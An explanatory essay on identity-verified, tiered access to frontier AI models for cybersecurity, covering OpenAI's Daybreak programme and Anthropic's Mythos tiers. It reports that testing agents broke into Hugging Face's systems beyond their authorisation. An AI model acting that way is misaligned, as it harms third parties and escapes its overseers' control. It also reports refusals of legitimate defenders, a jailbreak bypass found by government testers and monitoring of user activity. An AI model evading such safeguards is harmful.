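# Who gets full access to frontier AI: user verification, monitoring and tiered access in the name of safety

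## The argument for deciding who may use a model's full abilities

Tiered access means giving users different levels of an AI model's abilities according to who they are or what they have shown about themselves. Software companies have long sorted customers by what they pay. With safety tiers, a company holds back an ability because it fears what some people would do with it, then opens it to people it has vetted. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each limited a new model to small groups of trusted partners, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), so people outside those groups couldn't use the models even if they offered to pay the same price.

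The companies say that safety requires them to decide who may use a model's full abilities. Their argument rests on claims about models, users and attackers. It also depends on the model never leaving the company's computers, because otherwise the company could not control who uses it.

### What hosting lets a company control

Physically, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and the computers that run it. If the maker publishes the file, anyone can download, run and alter it, and the maker can no longer control who uses this *open-weight* model. The maker can instead keep the file on its own servers and let people send requests over the internet, through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and collect answers. Users of a hosted model see its answers but never the file. In *Structured Access*,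 Shevlane (2022) compared this arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Every request passes through the company's servers before an answer comes back, so the company can check it and decide what to allow. It can base that decision on who is asking, what they ask for, where the request comes from and how they have used the model before.

An AI company can learn about a user by running a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity before the company provides a service. The practice comes from banking. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes how financial institutions verify identities, draw up risk profiles and monitor transactions for signs of crime. An AI company can then base tiers of access on the result. In a *trusted access programme*, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, vetted users apply for a model with some safeguards loosened.

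Companies judge requests mostly with a *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those it rates as dangerous. The company has to choose how strict to make it. A stricter classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests (false positives) but misses fewer dangerous ones (false negatives). Some companies deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a *safety margin*, partly because users look for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block. After a flag, the company can refuse the request or send it to a less capable model, an arrangement called a *fallback*.

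Place can mean a country, an employer's network or another company's cloud service, and it is only a rough guide. An internet address suggests where a request comes from but doesn't show the user's nationality, which matters when a government order concerns foreign nationals. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company's more permissive models may come with limits on third-party platforms, because the company has less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of the request.

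A company can use the record of a customer's past use to find patterns that no single request reveals, and as grounds for withdrawing access later. *User profiling* means inferring someone's age, intent or trustworthiness from such records, or from identity data and behaviour. Some business customers have *zero data retention*, under which the provider stores no record of their requests and answers. OpenAI lists this among the reasons it may limit access, so a customer with secrets to keep may have to give up some privacy to get the stronger model.

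Shevlane distinguishes two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use a system, for what and how. A company can build them into the software or into the procedures around it. For example, a company that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could strip medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model alone and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting round those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Use controls achieve little without them, since anyone who holds the weights can train a safeguard away. Hosting the model provides much of this second kind of control automatically, because the user has no copy to alter.

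### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019, before companies used these access controls, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts, according to OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, and versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion later. OpenAI released the four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It found minimal evidence of misuse during that time and gave this as one reason for publishing the rest.

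Releasing GPT-2 in stages gained time, but on any given day everyone had the same version, whatever their intentions. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access either, though for different reasons. He points out that model size is a crude control because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and that nothing stopped users from modifying what they had downloaded.

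More fundamentally, he argues that when instructions have both good and bad applications, no amount of that information lets a person do only the good things. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either had a chatbot that didn't work or found substitute code online and had the complete one. Published information also spreads, and nobody can recall it. Stability AI had this problem in 2022, when it offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

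By then OpenAI had changed its method and was offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, from its own servers to approved users. It sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it would judge case by case (social media posts). Shevlane generalised from this example, defining *structured access* as a controlled interaction that prevents users from causing harm, deliberately or accidentally, and from getting around the restrictions. He noted that commercial factors partly motivated OpenAI's arrangement. They still partly motivate hosting, which lets a company bill users and protect its product from copying as well as screen for danger, so outsiders can infer little about why a company restricts access from the fact that it does.

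Proposals to add identity checks came a year later. In May 2023 Microsoft suggested that developers should "know the cloud" on which their models run and that, for sensitive uses, the cloud operator should know the customers who access the model. It left open who should collect and keep the customers' data. That October Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that the US government require firms that rent out computing power to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Unlike Microsoft, they wanted to identify who was building very capable models, above a threshold of computation, and did not discuss the everyday running of finished models.

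*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for cybersecurity, criticises developers for basing access decisions on an ability's harmful uses without asking whether defenders could safely adopt it. Under its alternative, *differential access*, developers should promote low-risk abilities widely, manage access to riskier ones through stronger customer checks and finer controls, and deny the most dangerous by default to all but a select few, favouring defenders at every level. On this view, access controls should let defenders in ahead of attackers, and controls that keep everyone out have failed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) is stricter about the most capable systems. It would confine them to hosted interfaces or structured agreements, "with identity, logging, and revocation", and holds that some systems should not exist under any access regime.

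### Four premises

Stripped down, the safety argument goes like this.

1. Some of a model's abilities can cause severe harm to people other than the user.
2. The same request can be harmless or harmful, so content alone cannot separate the two.
3. A user's identity and history carry information about intent.
4. The provider is the only party able to act in time.

So the provider should use identity and history to decide who gets those abilities. OpenAI states this conclusion in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), writing that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Each premise is an empirical claim that could be true in one field and false in another.

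The premise about severe harm depends on *uplift*, the harmful ability a person gains from a model beyond what they could get elsewhere. A trial could test this by giving novices a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for one, with some using the model and the rest using a search engine and other freely available models. If the group with the model got much further, that would support the premise, as would real attacks that depended on the model. The premise fails for a particular model if people can get the same help elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, made that objection about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, don't also pose, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved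 customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). His reading of one analysis is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter.

Restricting access to any one model may protect against misuse only for a limited time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) itself predicts that many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones, will soon be widely available. If so, the argument for restricting access becomes an argument for giving defenders a head start. OpenAI makes this argument in the action plan that Help Net Security describes in *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, which aims to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. Testing that claim would require measuring how long the head start lasts and how much defenders repair during it.

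The premise about ambiguous requests concerns *dual-use* knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might type to fix a flaw and an attacker might type to exploit one in someone else's code. The premise would be confirmed if experienced reviewers who saw only the text of such requests could not tell which came from attackers. It would be refuted if a classifier that read the same text, or the whole conversation, could separate attackers' requests from legitimate ones with few errors. Most of the reason for checking users' identities would then disappear. Some requests are clearly harmful, such as a request to steal passwords, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse those from everyone. Identity therefore matters only for ambiguous requests, and the share of requests that are ambiguous will differ between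 fields such as software and biology.

OpenAI's case for identifying users is that risk depends on the user, the trust signals around them and their level of access, as well as on the model. This combines two claims. The first is that, among people who send the same ambiguous request, those with a verified employer or a clean record do harm less often. A provider could check this against its own logs if it later learned who had done harm. The second is that identification deters misuse. People who have handed over a passport know that investigators can find them, and may behave better as a result, even if verification doesn't predict who will do harm. Stolen or rented accounts would undermine both claims. A trusted employee who turns to crime undermines the first, and a foreign intelligence service that doesn't fear prosecution undermines the second. Checks can also err against honest users,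 since a capable amateur with no employer to vouch for them looks riskier on paper than they are. Because attackers are rare among users, even an accurate check can stop far more honest people than dishonest ones.

The last claim in the argument is that only the provider can act in time, because it sees a request before the model answers, whereas the police normally arrive after the damage. Cases in which a provider cut off an attack in progress that nobody else could have noticed would support this claim. Evidence that somebody else could step in would count against it. Egan and Heim stress that a firm renting out computing power can suspend a customer at any time, though such a firm mostly sees how much computation the customer uses, which is little help in spotting a single dangerous request. The owner of a vulnerable program can also repair it without knowing who means to attack. Evidence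 that nobody can act in time, including the provider, would count against the claim too. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that restrictions cannot fully keep adversaries from getting similar abilities, since they can use open models just behind the frontier, steal better ones or develop their own.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. Turning away a defender also does harm, and the argument must weigh that harm against the harm prevented. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use AI freely while the organisations they attack go without. The premise about timing also shows only that the provider must enforce the access rules, not that it should write them. Shevlane's own comparison with a shop that refuses to sell alcohol to a child illustrates the difference, because the government sets the minimum age.

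### Harm to others and the user's own good

The argument's first premise is about harm to *others*, a condition that a long tradition in political philosophy treats as important. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to other people, which philosophers now call the harm principle. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion, though others may reason with people, warn them or plead with them for their own sake.

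Mill thought that harm to others makes interference permissible in principle, but not always wise. His discussion of poisons closely resembles the present problem. He argues that a ban would be right if people bought poison only to commit murder, but they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects those buyers too. He rejects requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, because this would make poison sometimes impossible and always expensive to get for legitimate uses. He prefers a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. This hardly burdens honest buyers, but it removes a poisoner's hope of escaping detection.

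An identity check with logging resembles the register, and an invitation-only tier resembles the certificate. But not all of Mill's reasons for liking the register apply to AI. The register deters people by making them easier to catch after a crime, so it suits crimes where the culprit is within reach and the damage is small enough to deal with afterwards. A defender of stricter tiers would say that a large cyberattack or a biological weapon meets neither condition. But Mill also warned that the power to prevent crime is far more open to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any legitimate freedom can be represented, "and fairly too", as making some crime easier. That argument is very easy to make about access to a model that helps with nearly everything.

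The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an act as paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done *only* because the actor believes it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. A restriction that keeps a possible attacker away from a hacking tool does not meet the third condition, because the company is protecting people whose computers could be attacked and need not have any view about what is good for the user. The restriction is therefore not paternalistic in the strict sense, though it may be unfair, useless or badly run, and a wrongly excluded user may find it insulting.

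A restriction becomes paternalistic when the provider judges what the user ought to want or can safely bear, for example by withholding an answer from an adult because it might upset them. Many real rules mix this motive with others, which is why Dworkin asks whether the word "only" in his definition of paternalism is too strong. He also describes *impure* paternalism, in which the rule interferes with more people than it protects. An age check that makes adults prove their age so that teenagers get a gentler model roughly fits this description. Mill exempts children from his principle because they need protection even against their own actions. But he strongly objected to limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation, which in his view treated working people as children. The same objection applies whenever an age check mistakes an adult for a minor.

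A company might answer that declining to sell something interferes with no one's liberty. Dworkin's first condition leaves room for this, since he doubts that a father interferes with his child's liberty by leaving money in trust when the child has no claim to it. Mill was thinking of laws and the pressure of public opinion rather than a shopkeeper's choices. The company's answer is strongest where other companies sell the same thing. A refusal affects the buyer much as a ban would if only one or two companies hold an ability that people need to defend themselves, or if all companies apply the same rule.

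### Who answers for a refusal

Any access check will turn away some people by mistake, and *accountability* concerns what happens then. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of public administration in the European Union, complains that the word has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines and lawsuits to a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them, as when parliament acts on a failing that an ombudsman has exposed. Bovens holds that explaining one's conduct without any possibility of consequences only provides information and does not count as accountability.

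This rules out openness and prior consultation, which are sometimes mistaken for accountability. A developer may publish a detailed *system card*, the document in which it reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, without owing a reply to any particular user it has excluded. Consulting users before writing the rules isn't accountability either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* draws a related distinction between accountability as a virtue and accountability as a mechanism. A company may have the virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, without any mechanism through which others can hold it to account.

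It also matters who is accountable to whom. Bovens traces the idea of accountability to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Subjects were then accountable to the king, but over the centuries the meaning reversed, and authorities are now accountable to citizens. Access programmes mostly use the word in the older sense. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* asks that every use of a top-tier system be traceable to an accountable party, and that party is the customer. OpenAI likewise wants access to rest on "verification, trust signals, and accountability". Logs and identity checks make users accountable to the provider, but they give a security researcher who has been wrongly turned away no way to hold the provider to account.

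Shevlane raises the worry that structured access concentrates power in developers who have a commercial interest in the outcome and may not have to account for their choices. He argues that publishing the weights would not solve this, because users would be free to do as they like but would have no say over what others do. He proposes placing developers' control over access within a wider system of rules, which governments or independent civil society bodies might set. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already made a similar proposal for early access, in which a neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets in, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

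OpenAI takes a different approach. It promises "clear, objective criteria", especially identity verification, and says that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Objective criteria reduce arbitrary choices, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and hear from people who unfairly fail them. In June 2026 the US government took over some of the decisions about access when OpenAI agreed to offer its model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, O'Brien reported. A customer the administration did not approve was now subject to the government's decision rather than OpenAI's, and the government was accountable for that decision only if someone could require it to give its reasons.

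## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding how much protection a model needs. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate a cyberattack and called its safeguards precautionary, Fortune (2026) reported. By late November the programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers of membership and a separate approval for its strongest model.

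### From pilot to Daybreak

The pilot mainly helped developers whose legitimate work had been wrongly flagged. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, safety classifiers monitored Codex for suspicious activity and rerouted risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, but affected developers could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI wanted very few users to need to join, and it planned to judge individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases.

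At first, OpenAI showed notices of the fallback only in a test version of Codex's command-line program. The thread *Ask HN* (2026) describes a subscriber who noticed on 12 February that Codex had become slower and had to turn on its logs to discover that GPT-5.2 was answering.

In April OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also added higher tiers, whose members could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and helps analysts take apart compiled programs without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, which was then to give its strongest model to only about 40 organisations. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

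OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, and in full in June, according to Mascellino (2026) in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. In August the company split membership into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for people who test systems by attacking them. It gave Red members another specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

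OpenAI then rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

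On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with subscribers and API developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI wanted businesses to deal with vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day for a "messy" rollout.

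A head start of days gives an organisation little time to find a flaw, write a fix and install it everywhere. But the version of Astra that ordinary subscribers were waiting for refuses most dangerous security work, so defenders keep their advantage as long as those refusals work. The refusals also block defenders who lack the right approval, many of whom were still waiting for a more permissive Astra in late November.

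### How an applicant gets in

Under the rules in force in late November, an individual applicant must be at least 18, live in a region where Daybreak is available and pay for an eligible ChatGPT plan. Before OpenAI will start checking their identity, the applicant must turn on the Advanced Account Security setting and register two sign-in methods, one of them a hardware security key. The key is a small physical device holding a cryptographic secret that nobody can copy off it. When the user registers it, OpenAI checks signed information about the model of key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to meet these requirements or lose access.

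The next step is an identity check, which one user described in February as a government document plus a "selfie" video, handled by the verification company Persona. The user complained in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* that paying $2,400 a year was no longer enough.

OpenAI reviews the request after the applicant passes the check, so passing doesn't guarantee access. It weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Companies apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security capabilities and planned work. Once OpenAI approves a company, an owner of its account chooses which employees or projects get access.

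Even then, OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so someone has to switch it on. Members may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell it or build it into services for their own customers. Companies that want to do so must go through a separate partner programme. OpenAI still blocks some activities for everyone, and in May it said these would continue to include credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems.

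OpenAI also monitors members. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the model when activity through the API passes certain thresholds. If a business gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation. A customer who thinks the loss of access is a mistake and can't wait for the 7-day period to end can contact support.

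Zero data retention hinders this monitoring, which depends on a record of earlier requests. For Astra, OpenAI has improved how its safeguards use context across conversations, and it also looks for abuse after the fact. Without a record, OpenAI has to make more decisions when a request arrives, so it adds blocks on individual requests for zero-retention customers. Those who want GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialised model, must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately.

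### What approval unlocks

A defender and an attacker may both type "find vulnerabilities in my code", so OpenAI makes the answer depend on the account. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates this with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites.

When a user asks for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or offers something safer, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a trusted user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack, which OpenAI demonstrated on a test server. Nothing in the request shows that the user owns the website or may attack it, so only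 the user's tier distinguishes a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems, from a criminal.

Blue removes the separate classifiers that screen security requests, but the model itself can still refuse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. The company tried both on an internal set of advanced requests, such as to bypass a login or chain several exploits together.

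| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue membership makes almost no difference for work of this kind, though OpenAI intends it for reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs, which the test didn't cover. The figure for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model available before August, is more surprising. OpenAI had already vetted the members who could use it, yet they would have got no answer to more than four in ten of these requests.

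What each tier gets also depends on the model, and the newest ones are the hardest to unlock. These were the rules in late November:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
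| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a researcher who works alone can pass every check and still get the same access to Astra as someone who passed none. On 1 September OpenAI said it would give Blue users access to Astra's advanced security abilities after an initial group of testers. In November it was still working on that, and had meanwhile released GPT-6.2 Astra under the stricter rule.

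OpenAI also restricts accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from them than from other accounts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company trained the model to do this. Neither announcement explains what makes an account risky or whether its owner finds out. A user in this group could easily mistake the stricter refusals for the model's normal behaviour and so see no reason to complain.

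### Who decides who gets to defend themselves

OpenAI wrote in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Seven months later, it told applicants on its help page that "approval is not automatic" and that no contract or purchase could guarantee access.

Read charitably, "centrally decide" means staff choosing names for a short list, since OpenAI was contrasting manual decisions with automated ones based on evidence such as identity verification. On that reading, the February pilot came close to meeting the claim, because developers who proved their identity regained access to the model. Everyone can still use the standard models for ordinary defensive work such as secure code review and patching.

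I don't think the charitable reading survives the current rules, though.

OpenAI has to judge whether an applicant can strengthen the wider ecosystem, because proof of identity doesn't show this. The criterion favours a large security vendor over an unknown hobbyist. The region rule excludes some defenders regardless of their record. Red is closed to individuals, with some exceptions that OpenAI doesn't explain, and GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval on top of Red.

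Automating the checks wouldn't make the scheme much less centralised if OpenAI still writes the criteria, runs the checks and can withdraw approval. A decentralised scheme would let others vouch for defenders, such as a professional body or the maintainers of a large open-source project. OpenAI does hand over one decision by letting an approved company choose which of its employees get access, but freelancers have no company to choose them.

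Later events have also undermined Matin's remark about winners and losers. In August OpenAI allowed companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build its models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Ordinary members may not do that, so a small security firm outside the partner programme can't sell products built on the models, but its rivals in the programme can. OpenAI has tried to widen access by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services, which it announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. That should help organisations that couldn't otherwise afford the tools, but OpenAI still chooses whom to subsidise.

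A company could reasonably answer that a model able to break into well-defended systems by itself calls for careful selection of users, and it may well be right. But that is an argument for deciding centrally, and OpenAI would then owe applicants the safeguards that usually accompany such power, such as reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal.

OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Persona's check and then repeatedly getting a message that their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". The researcher couldn't tell which of the two problems applied, and support had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the same person at once. OpenAI has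 some reason for secrecy, since fraudsters would study any explanation it gave, but criteria that applicants can't see are objective only in that a computer applies them consistently.

Even the consistency is in some doubt. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue members affected. It apologised for what it called its own error, but asked them to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

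### What is known about results

OpenAI did not say in its April, May or August announcements how many people it had admitted, turned away or later caught misusing the models. The "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams were targets for how many to admit. Without the actual numbers, outsiders can't work out how often the checks admit people who misuse the models or turn away legitimate users.

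OpenAI reports that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities by April, and that the company had given free scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects. These figures are good evidence that AI helps defenders, but we can learn little from them about tiered access, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the fixes depended on a vetted user getting an answer that the standard model would have refused.

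The August figures come from OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could combine them to escape one of the browser's protective barriers. The model also found at least five flaws in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database and over 400 in the core of another operating system. Google had fixed the V8 problem by the time of the announcement, while OpenAI was still working with partners to disclose and repair the others.

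The evidence of how members benefit is mostly testimonials. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He was an early-access partner quoted in OpenAI's announcement, so his account shows that such results are possible, but not that they are typical.

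It is equally hard to estimate the rate of false warnings from complaints. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a developer reports receiving a warning after building a web page editor, and says the email didn't identify the activity that triggered it. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify this report, but OpenAI expected mistakes with Astra, including interruptions to work with no obvious connection to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

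How well the programme prevents misuse depends heavily on how reliably the standard models refuse people who haven't joined. The Decoder reported that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a broad bypass of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in about six hours, and that OpenAI responded with several updates, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. OpenAI had said that the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview mainly refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and was not much more capable. Anyone who bypassed the public model's safeguards would therefore have had much of the capability that the vetting was meant to restrict.

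OpenAI has since improved those refusals. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% don't necessarily lead to successful attacks, because classifiers and monitoring add further protection, but an answer from Astra is also far more dangerous than one from Sol.

### What an identity check can show about intent

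A successful check shows that a person matching a document was present at the time of application. The hardware key makes it more likely that the same person is still using the account. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) presents the setting as protection against account takeover, which matters here because a criminal who can't pass the check might otherwise steal an account from someone who has. But the key is not evidence of its owner's intentions, since a dishonest member can use it as easily as an honest one.

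OpenAI learns a little more about a user when their employer applies on their behalf. That user probably has a legitimate reason to analyse malware, and could lose their job for misusing the access.

Whether a break-in is legitimate often depends on authorisation rather than intent. A penetration tester and an intruder may run the same commands against the same server, both intending to break in, but the server's owner has hired the tester. OpenAI recognised this in May, when it wrote that it would need to be surer of a user's identity, targets and authorisation before it could widen access. An identity document shows only who the user is. For targets and authorisation, OpenAI relies largely on members' promises, its monitoring and the limits that customers build into their own tools. In some cases it could ask for more direct evidence, for example by having users prove that they control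 a website before the model attacks it. Companies that issue security certificates already require similar proof. This would help less with software that runs on other people's machines.

A session can also cause harm even when the user is trustworthy. Earlier in 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on exploit-writing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself was the user. When OpenAI later recreated the conditions with decoy targets and without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI now runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions, and they can stop any user's task if it appears to go beyond what the user authorised.

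## Claude Mythos and Anthropic's verification tiers

In April 2026, while OpenAI was expanding its security programme, Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it considered the general-purpose model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a model as good. In October, it replaced this hand-picked group with three tiers to which paying customers can apply.

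### The decision to withhold a model

The public first heard of Mythos in March, when Anthropic accidentally published a draft blog post. The company warned in the draft of coming models that could exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in several security companies fell between 5% and 11%.

Anthropic made its formal announcement on 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to the model to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

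Its main evidence was that Mythos Preview had, over a few weeks, found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

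The people who maintain each program had already patched these three examples, so outsiders could check them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of the flaw. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match. Until then, readers had to take most of the thousands of flaws on trust.

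Outside testing soon supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic described both results in a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some independent observers, including the software developer Simon Willison, accepted the restriction from the start (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

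Anthropic then widened access in stages. On 2 June it added 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got the model too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dual-use security work.

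In August Anthropic put the successor model, Mythos 5, inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a business customer's code. These customers receive reports of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, because a malicious customer can't ask for an attack. Direct access to the current version, Mythos 5.2, still requires vetting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The starting price of Mythos 5.2 is about a third of Mythos Preview's, so for many defenders the vetting is now a bigger obstacle than the cost.

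### The head-start argument

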